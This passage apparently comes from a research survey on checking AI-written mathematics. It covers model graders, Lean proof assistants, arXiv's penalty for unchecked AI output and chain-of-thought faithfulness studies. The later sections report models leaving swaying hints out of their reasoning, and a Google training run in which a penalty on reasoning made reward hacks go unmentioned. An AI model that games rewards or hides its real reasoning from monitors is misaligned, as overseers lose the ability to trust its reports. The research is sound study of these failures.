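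### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, arXiv announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, posted the statement on X. According to the statement, as quoted by 404 Media, the penalty applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors never checked what the model wrote. His examples are hallucinated references and leftover comments from the model, such as an offer to make further changes. The penalty is a one-year ban, followed by a restriction on submissions. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained in CERN Courier (2026) that some authors must then submit already peer-reviewed work, typically three times, before the restriction ends. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. It finds suspect papers through a detection program and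 readers' complaints.

The demand for incontrovertible evidence is sensible when most automatic flags may be wrong, but it means someone has to check each case. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

There is little evidence yet of the ban's effect. The audits of papers described here all used material from before the announcement, so they can't show whether fabricated references have become less common since. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that submissions kept growing, to a record 40,363 in September. On 1 October, arXiv also limited how many papers each person can submit, yet it received about 42,000 that month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*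 (Times Higher Education, 2026). These totals don't show whether authors now check their references more carefully. But monthly submissions have doubled since September 2024, so the number of fabricated references on arXiv could grow even if the ban lowers their rate.

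## Checking whether the conclusion follows: model graders and proof assistants

A proof's argument can fail even when every reference in it is real and correctly quoted. Finding the error requires following the argument, and specialists can't read every proof that models now write. Software can do some of this checking. A model grader evaluates an ordinary written proof, much as a referee would. A proof assistant such as Lean handles only proofs in a formal language, but it checks every step mechanically.

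### Grading steps instead of answers

A step grader splits a solution into numbered steps, then either labels each one right or wrong or looks for the first error. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt of the second kind, which tells the model to read from the beginning, stop at the first wrong step or unjustified leap, quote it and give a verdict. The prompt also tells the model to reject any proof that applies a theorem without verifying its hypotheses. In the flawed cosine solution, such a grader should stop at "It is standard that this converges", even though the algebra after that sentence is correct.

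Stopping at the first error avoids deciding how to mark a valid deduction from a false premise. Kong and colleagues do something similar when they score graders against expert annotations. They separate fatal errors, which break the whole proof, from recoverable ones, and ignore everything after the first fatal error. A grader gets 1 point for an exact match with the expert, 0.75 for a basic match, 0.5 for a poor match and 0 for the opposite verdict. A grader can therefore get half credit for rejecting a bad proof even if it largely misses why the proof fails.

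The early step graders were process reward models, which learn from labelled steps to score new ones. Developers use the scores to train another model or to pick the best of several solutions. The labels are expensive. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that PRM800K, a widely used set from 2023, needed about 800,000 of them from human annotators.

*ProcessBench* (2024) became a standard test for such graders. For each of its 3,400 solutions, the grader must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Among solutions with correct final answers, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the MATH competition set and 51.8% for the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. The reward-modelling study described earlier found such cases to be extremely rare on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The two studies used different models and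 may also have defined errors differently.

### Fifty steps at 99%

Long proofs are fragile because one bad step can ruin them. If a proof has 50 steps, each of which is right with a probability of 99% independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If each step of a proof is 99% reliable and errors are independent, a 100-step proof has a 37% chance of being entirely right. For a 50-step proof to have a 90% chance, each step would need to be about 99.8% reliable.

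The steps of a real proof aren't equally risky. Suppose 49 of 50 steps never fail and the other fails half the time. The average reliability is still 99% per step, but the proof is right only 50% of the time. First Proof's referees described something closer to this, with careful detail on routine steps and a gap at the hard one. Errors can also cluster, as when a model misreads a definition and so gets five steps wrong. For a given error rate per step, clustering leaves more proofs with no errors.

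The same multiplication applies to the grader's false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, it will raise at least one false alarm on 39% of sound 50-step proofs. *LeanSide* (2026) reports false alarms from a system that uses Lean behind the scenes to check ordinary written proofs. Experts judged 56 of the 137 proofs in its user studies fully correct, but the system marked 11 of those as containing an error and four as incomplete, a total of 27% of the correct proofs.

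### Current graders on hard proofs

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four recent commercial models as graders. Hard2Verify consists of AI solutions to olympiad-level and Putnam problems, and IMO-GradingBench contains graded olympiad proofs. For both, the table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs the grader passes and the share of flawed proofs it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%. The ProcessBench column combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions slightly differently.

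| Grader | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 83.2 | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 84.5 |

These are good scores, but a balanced accuracy of 85% still means that the two error rates average 15%. The errors also overlap. On another 200 proofs, all four models mislabeled at least one step in the same 26. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number of such proofs would have been less than one. Either the models share weaknesses or some of the official labels are wrong.

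Some of the labels may be wrong, because they came from Lean. To avoid paying annotators, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write each step of a proof in both prose and Lean. The model did not see whether Lean accepted the step. They labeled the first step that failed in Lean, and every step after it, "incorrect". They then used a second model to try to discard cases in which only the Lean code was wrong.

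An audit by Claude Opus 5 found that this filter was unreliable. Of 30 steps flagged because a lemma's formal conditions did not hold, Opus judged 26 mathematically sound. The researchers removed that class of errors, along with other failures of the formal code. The most common remaining error was an unjustified assumption, and Opus judged 13 of 30 steps flagged for this to be sound. Opus is also a model grader, so its verdicts are not fully reliable either.

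Even so, the labels were useful for training. A four-billion-parameter model scored 72.8 on Hard2Verify after training on them, compared with 63.1 after the same amount of training on PRM800K. On *ProcessBench*, the model trained on PRM800K did better, scoring 83.0 compared with 74.9. The benchmarks differ in how they treat steps that are true but poorly justified. *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, while Lean rejects any step it can't verify. Lean's stricter standard is more useful for finding unsupported premises.

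Another way to get reliable labels is to take a correct proof and deliberately add errors to it. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, making 48 faulty solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad with errors that included unjustified uses of lemmas. Two experts marked the solutions from 0 to 7. They agreed with each other more than any of 20 models agreed with them, scoring 0.76 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. Yet the two experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time, and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Some disagreement with an expert is therefore not evidence that a model grades badly.

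### Graders that are too generous

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) is the largest comparison of model graders with experts on university-level proofs. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems in subjects from analysis to graph theory. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1, and seven models also marked them. A mark of 0.9 or more counted as a pass, and the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

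| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Flawed share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 27% |

(The last column follows from the other two and the experts' pass rate.)

The overall pass rate is a poor measure of a grader because passing flawed proofs and failing sound ones partly cancel out in the total. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the sound ones, the worst rate of the seven graders for sound proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues still describe it as the best aligned by overall pass rate, since its rate was only 4.5 points above the experts'. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, which passed the smallest share of flawed proofs, passed more than a third of them.

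How generously the models graded varied by field. On average, Llama 4 Maverick marked combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did, while Grok 4 marked complex analysis proofs 0.15 lower. The researchers suggest that in complex analysis, the models marked proofs down for leaving out routine steps that experts accept. In combinatorics, the models seem to have rewarded proofs that only looked rigorous.

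All seven models missed a circular step when grading a proof for one algebra problem. The problem concerned maps φ from the numbers a + b√5, with a and b rational, to themselves that preserve addition and multiplication. The proof, by OpenAI's o3-deep-research, needed the fact that φ(q) = q for every rational number q, but its argument for this already assumed that φ(q) = q. The expert gave the proof 0.5, while models including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 gave it full marks.

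The fact is true and takes two lines to prove. Since φ(1) = 1, adding repeatedly gives φ(n) = n for whole numbers, and then n × φ(m/n) = φ(m) = m. A grader that recognises a true statement may not check how the proof supports it, which would make unsupported premises particularly easy to miss when they are correct.

When Gonzalez and colleagues told GPT-5.2 Pro to penalise advanced theorems used without derivation, the correlation between its marks and the experts' barely changed, going from 0.69 to 0.67. This is weak evidence that the model ignored the instruction, because the experts had marked by the more permissive rules. The graders are also about a year old, and newer models are probably better.

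### What a pass is worth

Suppose 60% of the proofs a grader sees are sound, and that it passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Of 100 proofs, it passes 54 sound and 8 unsound ones. The share of passed proofs that are unsound is

8/(54 + 8) ≈ 13%

This grader has a balanced accuracy of 85%, about the same as Claude Fable 5.1 on olympiad proofs. If only 20 of 100 proofs were sound, it would pass 18 sound and 16 unsound ones, so 47% of its passes would be wrong. A smaller share of proofs is sound on hard problems, so a pass is least reliable on open problems, where people most want one.

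A harness makes this worse if it keeps generating attempts until the grader accepts one. On a problem the model cannot solve, every attempt is unsound. If the grader has a 20% chance of wrongly accepting each attempt, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, saw something similar with an open problem about error-correcting codes. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded twelve attempts that claimed a solution, and all three had to approve an attempt for it to be accepted. Gemini approved three that GPT-5.4 rejected, and described one as "mathematically rigorous, complete". A system with Gemini as its only grader would have accepted all three. Gemini had also written ten of the twelve attempts, so it may have been approving its own work. No expert has examined these three attempts.

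Added graders can also fail without any visible sign. In ten of the twelve cases, Claude's review came back as an error or unreadable output, and the program recorded it as a rejection. The program could not have accepted a correct proof in those cases, and its output didn't show that anything had gone wrong.

If two graders like the one above made independent mistakes, requiring both to pass a proof would cut the share of passed proofs that are unsound from 13% to about 3%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the seven graders all missed the same circular step and the four mislabelled the same 26 proofs.

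Another option is to make a single grader stricter. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a grading procedure that cut wrong passes of written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. It also failed more sound proofs, and overall agreement with human graders did not improve. A stricter grader can still be useful if a larger share of the proofs it passes are sound. If the grader above passed 8% of unsound proofs instead of 20%, and 82% of sound ones instead of 90%, it would still be right 86% of the time, but only 6% of the proofs it passed would be unsound.

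### Splitting a proof into blocks

A grader that reads a long proof in one go has to keep track of what each earlier result established and under which assumptions. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) first have a model rewrite the proof as blocks, still in ordinary language. Each block states its premises, conclusion and argument, and lists the other blocks it uses. No block may depend on itself, even through other blocks, which rules out circular reasoning between them.

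The checking then has four steps:

1. A model translates the proof into blocks. It can also compare the result with the original and repair any differences.
2. The same model checks each block separately. It takes the conclusions of the other blocks as given but has to confirm that their premises hold where the argument uses them.
3. Another call collects the complaints, discounts trivial ones such as typing errors and gives a verdict.
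4. The system can repeat the process several times and reject the proof if any run finds an error.

An AI solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad proved early on that a set S of numbers cannot contain both d and −d. It later used this result as if all nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The two statements are far enough apart in the original text for a reader to confuse them. The block version puts the correct premise right beside the argument that misuses it, and the grader caught the error.

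To test grading on research mathematics, the researchers built a benchmark from First Proof's June referee reports. It contains 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct, with 24 distinct errors. They used only proofs on which the referees agreed. A grader scores by identifying what is wrong and where. Both methods used GPT-5.5 with web search and were instructed to check that the proof used every cited result correctly.

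| | Plain grader | Block grader |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 24 errors found | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Share of complaints that matched a real error | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The block grader found about 16 errors and the plain one about 13, with nearly the same rate of false complaints. Repeating the check raised the share of errors the block grader found to 0.71 and hardly helped the plain one. A difference of three errors is small, and the benchmark's three correct proofs are too few to show how often either method would reject a sound one. GPT-5.5 also extracted the list of errors from the reports and matched the complaints against it.

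Larger tests support the result. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, the block method also beat the plain grader, this time using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. But even with eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the 109 known errors.

Splitting up a proof doesn't give the grader missing background. If a block relies on a theorem from a specialist paper, the grader still needs the theorem's statement, either from training or by looking it up. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, which also checks proofs piece by piece, reports that its hardest cases were flawed proofs that presented unfamiliar false mathematics in a rigorous-looking form. ChatGPT's invented lemmas in First Proof fit that description.

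### How Lean treats a citation

Lean looks up every name in a library of proved statements, so it does not rely on recognising a theorem. In the code below, each theorem's statement follows the colon and its proof follows ":=".

```lean
theorem sound (n m : Nat) (h : m ≤ n) : n - m + m = n :=
  Nat.sub_add_cancel h

theorem invented (n m : Nat) (h : m ≤ n) : n - m + m = n :=
  Nat.varga_osterholm h

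theorem misapplied (n m : Nat) : n - m + m = n :=
  Nat.sub_add_cancel

theorem skipped (n m : Nat) : n - m + m = n :=
  sorry

#print axioms skipped
```

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 + 5 is 5, not 2. The statement n − m + m = n therefore needs the condition that m is at most n.

- **sound** cites a library theorem by name and supplies the condition, here called h. Lean accepts it.
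- **invented** cites the made-up Varga–Osterholm theorem. Lean reports an error because the library has no such name.
- **misapplied** cites the real theorem without its condition. Lean reports an error because the theorem only promises the result if m ≤ n.
- **skipped** contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean lets it through with a warning, even though the statement is false without the condition.

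The last line prints a list of what "skipped" assumes without proof, and the list includes an entry called sorryAx. This command matters because, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains, a theorem can show the usual tick marks in the editor even if another theorem it depends on contains "sorry". The list for a finished proof should contain nothing beyond the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. A model could also declare the Varga–Osterholm theorem to be an axiom and build on it. Lean would accept the proof, but the list would include the extra axiom.

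Lean therefore handles four of the five faults in the cosine example. It rejects invented and misapplied theorems. Misquoting a real theorem does not affect the check, because Lean uses the stored statement, not the model's version. An unsupported premise has to appear as "sorry" or an extra axiom. Lean does not detect the fifth fault, attribution failure.

Someone still has to run these checks properly. The manual treats unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with a program called comparator. A trusted person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file. Comparator then confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement with the same definitions, and can run several independently written checkers on the proof. The extra checkers guard against bugs in Lean itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician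 who tests such claims, reports at least one bug that affected Lean's soundness.

A proof's size can also make it hard to check. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the same mathematician's computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that the code passed only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

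Lean can confirm that a formal statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. People would discover this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement.

Accidentally weakening a statement is more dangerous, since the weaker version may well be provable. In the cosine problem, a model could prove that some number L satisfies cos L = L and call the theorem "cosine_sequence_converges". Lean would accept it because it doesn't check whether a theorem's name matches its statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns about the same mismatch, using a statement named "TheRiemannHypothesis" that is actually something else.

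A formal statement is easier to read when more of its terms are already defined in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts review. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the groups defined in that library.

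He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. That makes sense for a classification, because a wrong definition of one group would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem false. But a proof would not rule out that a statement is too weak.

The meaning of a formal theorem can also change after someone has checked it. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes joining two large libraries to prove a result that links number theory with one of those groups. When later work reuses definitions that nobody has compared with the intended mathematics, the library builds up what Guu calls "semantic debt". The code still passes its checks, but users lose track of which mathematical claims it supports.

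### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all written by an internal model. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By then, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The difficulty of that comparison varies widely. One of the papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The theorem's Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so an expert can check it in minutes.

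In November, Xena reported that about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* had described the code only as formalizations of "many of the proofs" and promised to add more. But a reader who saw "comes with a Lean proof" could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked. The Xena post adds that for many of the papers, nobody had yet done the full set of checks, though its author had no reason to expect failures.

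By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 proofs and withdrawn three others because of a sign error. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This fits the idea that Lean catches such errors, but it is weak evidence. About 45% of the papers had some Lean code, so even three unrelated errors would all have been in papers without it 17% of the time by chance.

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean confirms only the theorem, not the paper's account of it. A paper could still cite an invented result at the hard step while its Lean file proves that step in another way. The theorem would be true, but someone learning from the paper would also learn a false result, so a model grader or a human referee still has to check the prose.

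### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI asked a committee of five physicists and mathematicians to examine its proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. The committee's statements appear in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). In early November, the committee was checking whether the definitions were standard and whether the formal proof agreed with the informal account.

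On 25 November the committee reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "initially a bit too weak", because it did not establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The proof had therefore been good enough from the start, but Lean's check of the first theorem could not have shown this. Writing the stronger tests required people who knew what should distinguish Yang–Mills theory from other theories.

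The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction is based on. Lean could not have detected this, because a Lean file has to name every library theorem it uses but not the papers that supplied its ideas. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models, therefore treats originality and external review as separate from correctness when assessing research claims. OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases.

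A Lean proof also doesn't show how the model found it. For the October release, OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces".

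## Experiments on the trace: does it produce the answer, and can it reveal an error?

The reasoning trace may show how a model found its proof and may contain signs of an error that are missing from the written solution. For example, OpenAI's evidence that o1 sometimes seemed aware it was inventing references came from traces. Such evidence is only as reliable as the trace is faithful. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the trace or the prompt and observing the effect on the answer.

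### Cutting, corrupting and hinting

Suppose a model's trace for the cosine problem starts at 1, computes values until they settle near 0.739, and then builds the Banach argument. A researcher could intervene in any of these ways:

- **Cut the trace short.** The researcher deletes everything after the first few steps and makes the model answer at once. If the answer changes, the model needed something in the deleted part.
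- **Insert a mistake.** The researcher changes one step, for instance by writing cos 1 = 0.640 instead of 0.540, and lets the model continue from there. If the answer changes, the model was probably using that step.
- **Plant a hint.** The researcher leaves the trace alone and adds a remark to the prompt, such as "My professor says the limit is 0.5". If the answer changes to 0.5 and the trace never mentions the professor, the trace has left out something that affected the answer.

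Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added hints to prompts in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was (A). Such hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. The models' explanations defended the wrong answers without mentioning the hints.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut and corrupted the reasoning of Claude models. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the link between the written reasoning and the answer varied substantially from task to task. Both early studies used ordinary models prompted to reason step by step, not models trained for reasoning.

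### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

Suppose the researcher inserts the wrong value cos 1 = 0.640 into the trace and the model still answers 0.739. The model may have computed the answer before it wrote anything, in which case the trace played no part in producing it. Or it may have corrected the wrong value without writing the correction down, in which case the trace contributed to the answer but is incomplete.

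The model may also have used the wrong value as written. Repeated cosines converge to 0.739 from every starting value, so the error fades over a few more steps. The test would then show no effect even though the trace was faithful. A similar problem arises whenever a trace derives a result twice and the researcher corrupts only one derivation.

Cutting the trace has the same problem. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which corrupting a step no longer affected the answer past a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the trace's length. The last steps may have been for show, or the answer may already have been written by then. In the cosine trace, the Banach argument comes after the number 0.739 and might well lie beyond that horizon. It would then have no influence on the number, even though it is the only part of the trace that proves anything.

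The same paper proposes measuring separately whether a step is necessary for the answer and whether it is sufficient. The method needs only ordinary API access, so researchers can apply it to commercial models. But those models' raw traces are hidden, and testing the visible steps can't show whether the hidden ones produced the answer.

### How often models mention a hint

In a hint experiment, researchers find the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, then count how many of the traces for those questions mention the hint. If the model switches on 40 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those traces, the mention rate is 25%.

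That was the average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet across the six kinds of hint that Chen and colleagues (2025) tested in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The average for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports the result as 1–20%, which fits many of the individual settings but is below both averages.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", without planting hints. They checked how often a model consistently gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on. They also describe models using illogical steps to make a guess at a hard mathematics problem look like a proof.

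Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the hint in 75% of cases in Chen and colleagues' study and rationalised a contradictory answer in 0.04% of cases in Arcuschin and colleagues' study. These results don't conflict, because Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which the hint had already swayed the model, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted ordinary questions, and nothing may have gone wrong on most of those. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases were counted.

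The 2026 figures are for open-weight models. *Lie to Me* compares models from several families, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports rates from 39.7% to 89.9% for 12 models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Training method predicted the rate better than size did. The range is wide, and we can't infer from it where Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would fall.

It is unclear how rewarding correct answers affects faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 experiment in which such rewards lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Chen and colleagues had found that this kind of training raised faithfulness at first but that the gains then levelled off.

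A planted hint is much like a source that a model uses without credit. First Proof's referees could not tell whether some systems had drawn on earlier papers. A trace that mentioned such a paper would be strong evidence that the model used it. But if models leave out most of the hints they use, the lack of a mention would be weak evidence that the model worked independently.

### Google's misplaced penalty

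Training can make this problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

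| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first row shows a 61% fall in hacking-related words, which could easily be mistaken for an equal fall in hacks, or in hacks that the model openly discussed. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by 26%, in line with the second row. The hacks that the reasoning did not mention would rise from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would fall by only 10%, from about 89 to 80.

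In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from whatever assigned the penalty, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The experiment was about reward hacking, but the same thing could happen with invented references. If a new model's traces contain fewer remarks like "I can't look this up, so I'll give a plausible title", the model may be inventing fewer titles or just writing fewer such remarks. A count of the faults that models disclose in their traces is best treated as a minimum. Comparing two models on such a count is risky unless one knows that training put no pressure on either model's trace. Checking whether the cited papers exist avoids this problem, because the check doesn't depend on the trace.

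### RACE and agreement between samples

Hint experiments test whether a trace accurately records how the model reached its answer. Hallucination detectors have the more modest aim of predicting from the trace whether the answer is wrong. Most detectors look for statistical signs of error, whereas model graders judge whether each step follows from the ones before it.

The usual score for a detector is the AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A score well below 50% means the detector tends to rate right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

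RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation), a detector for reasoning models, asks a model the same question several times. As Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, describe it, RACE combines four signals:

- **Consistency between traces:** whether the samples follow similar reasoning.
- **Uncertainty of the answer:** how much the final answers differ.
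- **Alignment:** whether the reasoning supports the answer that follows it. Yao and colleagues' cases of traces that disagree with their answers would fail here.
- **Coherence:** whether the steps within one trace fit together.

The first two signals can't expose an error that the model makes every time. If ten traces for the cosine problem all call convergence "standard" and end at 0.739, they agree perfectly. The other two signals could in principle expose the unsupported claim of convergence, but the text of such a trace is coherent and its answer follows from that claim.

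### Probes on a model's activations

Another kind of detector uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers collect activations from many right and wrong answers and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. This requires access to the activations, so outsiders can use the method on open-weight models but not on Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra.

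Most probes evaluate a complete answer. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published in January, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect hallucinations while the model was still reasoning. They used three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and treated each sentence as a step. They took a weighted average of the token activations in each step, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first because later tokens carry information from the whole sentence.

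One probe estimates whether the current step is wrong or unsupported. A second probe estimates whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. Their estimates can differ because a model may make an error and then correct it, or take several sound steps from a false premise. In the published examples, the second estimate rises quickly after an error and falls only after several correct steps.

### How the steps got their labels

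Training these probes required a label for every step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first compared each final answer with the correct one, so it knew whether the answer was right when it labelled the steps. For incorrect answers, it had to identify where the reasoning went wrong, and for correct answers, it had to check that any earlier error had been corrected.

Lu and colleagues then discarded traces whose last label conflicted with the final answer or whose labels showed an unexplained recovery or collapse after a long run of steps. Experts reviewed 5% of the remaining traces and agreed with more than 96% of the labels, a figure not corrected for chance agreement.

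Telling Claude the outcome probably made the labels more consistent, but it also ties them to the final answer. The researchers kept a trace with a right answer only if it ended in the "not hallucinated" state. A cosine trace that relies on the invented Varga–Osterholm theorem and ends at the correct answer, 0.739, could have a bad label at that step, but its overall label at the end must still be "not hallucinated". The second probe is therefore trained to predict whether the answer will be right rather than whether the argument is sound.

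The paper describes its data as more than 10,000 traces with over 200,000 steps, more than 40,000 of them hallucinated. But its table lists 9,900 questions, of which about 8,200 gave usable traces. The step counts are consistent with the table, whose percentages imply about 54,000 hallucinated steps.

### What identifying 78% means

Lu and colleagues report that their method correctly identifies 78% of cases as the reasoning unfolds. The figure matches the second probe's accuracy on right and wrong answers together at the last step of Llama's traces, so it seems to be overall accuracy rather than the share of hallucinations caught. The last column of the table shows the accuracy a program would get by always giving the more common verdict, assuming the test data had the same mix of answers as the whole set.

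| Model | Share of final answers that were wrong | Probe's accuracy at the last step | Always giving the more common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.5% | 78.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 76.1% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 48.3% | 87.5% | 51.7% |

The probe is only about five points better than calling every answer wrong for Llama, but 36 points better for the DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained for reasoning. The AUCs at the last step show a similar pattern, at 72.7% for Llama, 81.1% for Qwen and 92.2% for DeepSeek.

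The step probe caught only 31–34% of the bad steps in the first third of Llama's traces, compared with over 80% in the last third. About three quarters of its alarms were correct throughout. A user who relied on it to stop a bad argument early would therefore miss most of the errors when stopping would save the most work.

### FORCE and REMOVE

A detector that predicts wrong answers well may be assessing the reasoning or just reacting to the final answer. In May 2026, Zollicoffer and colleagues proposed two tests to distinguish these. FORCE replaces the final answer in every sample with the correct one, in a standard format, and leaves the reasoning unchanged. REMOVE deletes the lines that state the answer, such as "Final Answer: 12". Each response keeps its original label, so a response with a bad derivation still counts as wrong after FORCE corrects its answer. A detector that assesses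 the reasoning should still detect it.

The researchers ran eight detectors on five models, with ten samples per question. The four benchmarks covered mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science, causal claims and puzzles about who holds which object after a series of swaps. The table averages the paper's individual AUCs over the five models.

| Detector | What it measures | MATH-500, FORCE | MATH-500, REMOVE | All four, FORCE | All four, REMOVE |
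|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMR | Exact repetition of the answer | 50.0 | 55.3 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| NSN | Number and spread of different meanings | 50.0 | 66.6 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| NCP | Contradictions between responses | 67.8 | 68.1 | 54.6 | 54.8 |
| BSC | Similarity of wording, by word embeddings | 62.5 | 64.4 | 57.2 | 56.3 |
| NCS | Similarity of whole responses | 69.6 | 72.2 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| SEU | Disagreement between response embeddings | 58.9 | 69.8 | 52.6 | 57.4 |
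| RACE | The four signals described above | 58.1 | 70.2 | 53.1 | 59.7 |
| TRACT | Style and vocabulary of the reasoning | 71.7 | 73.8 | 67.2 | 68.0 |

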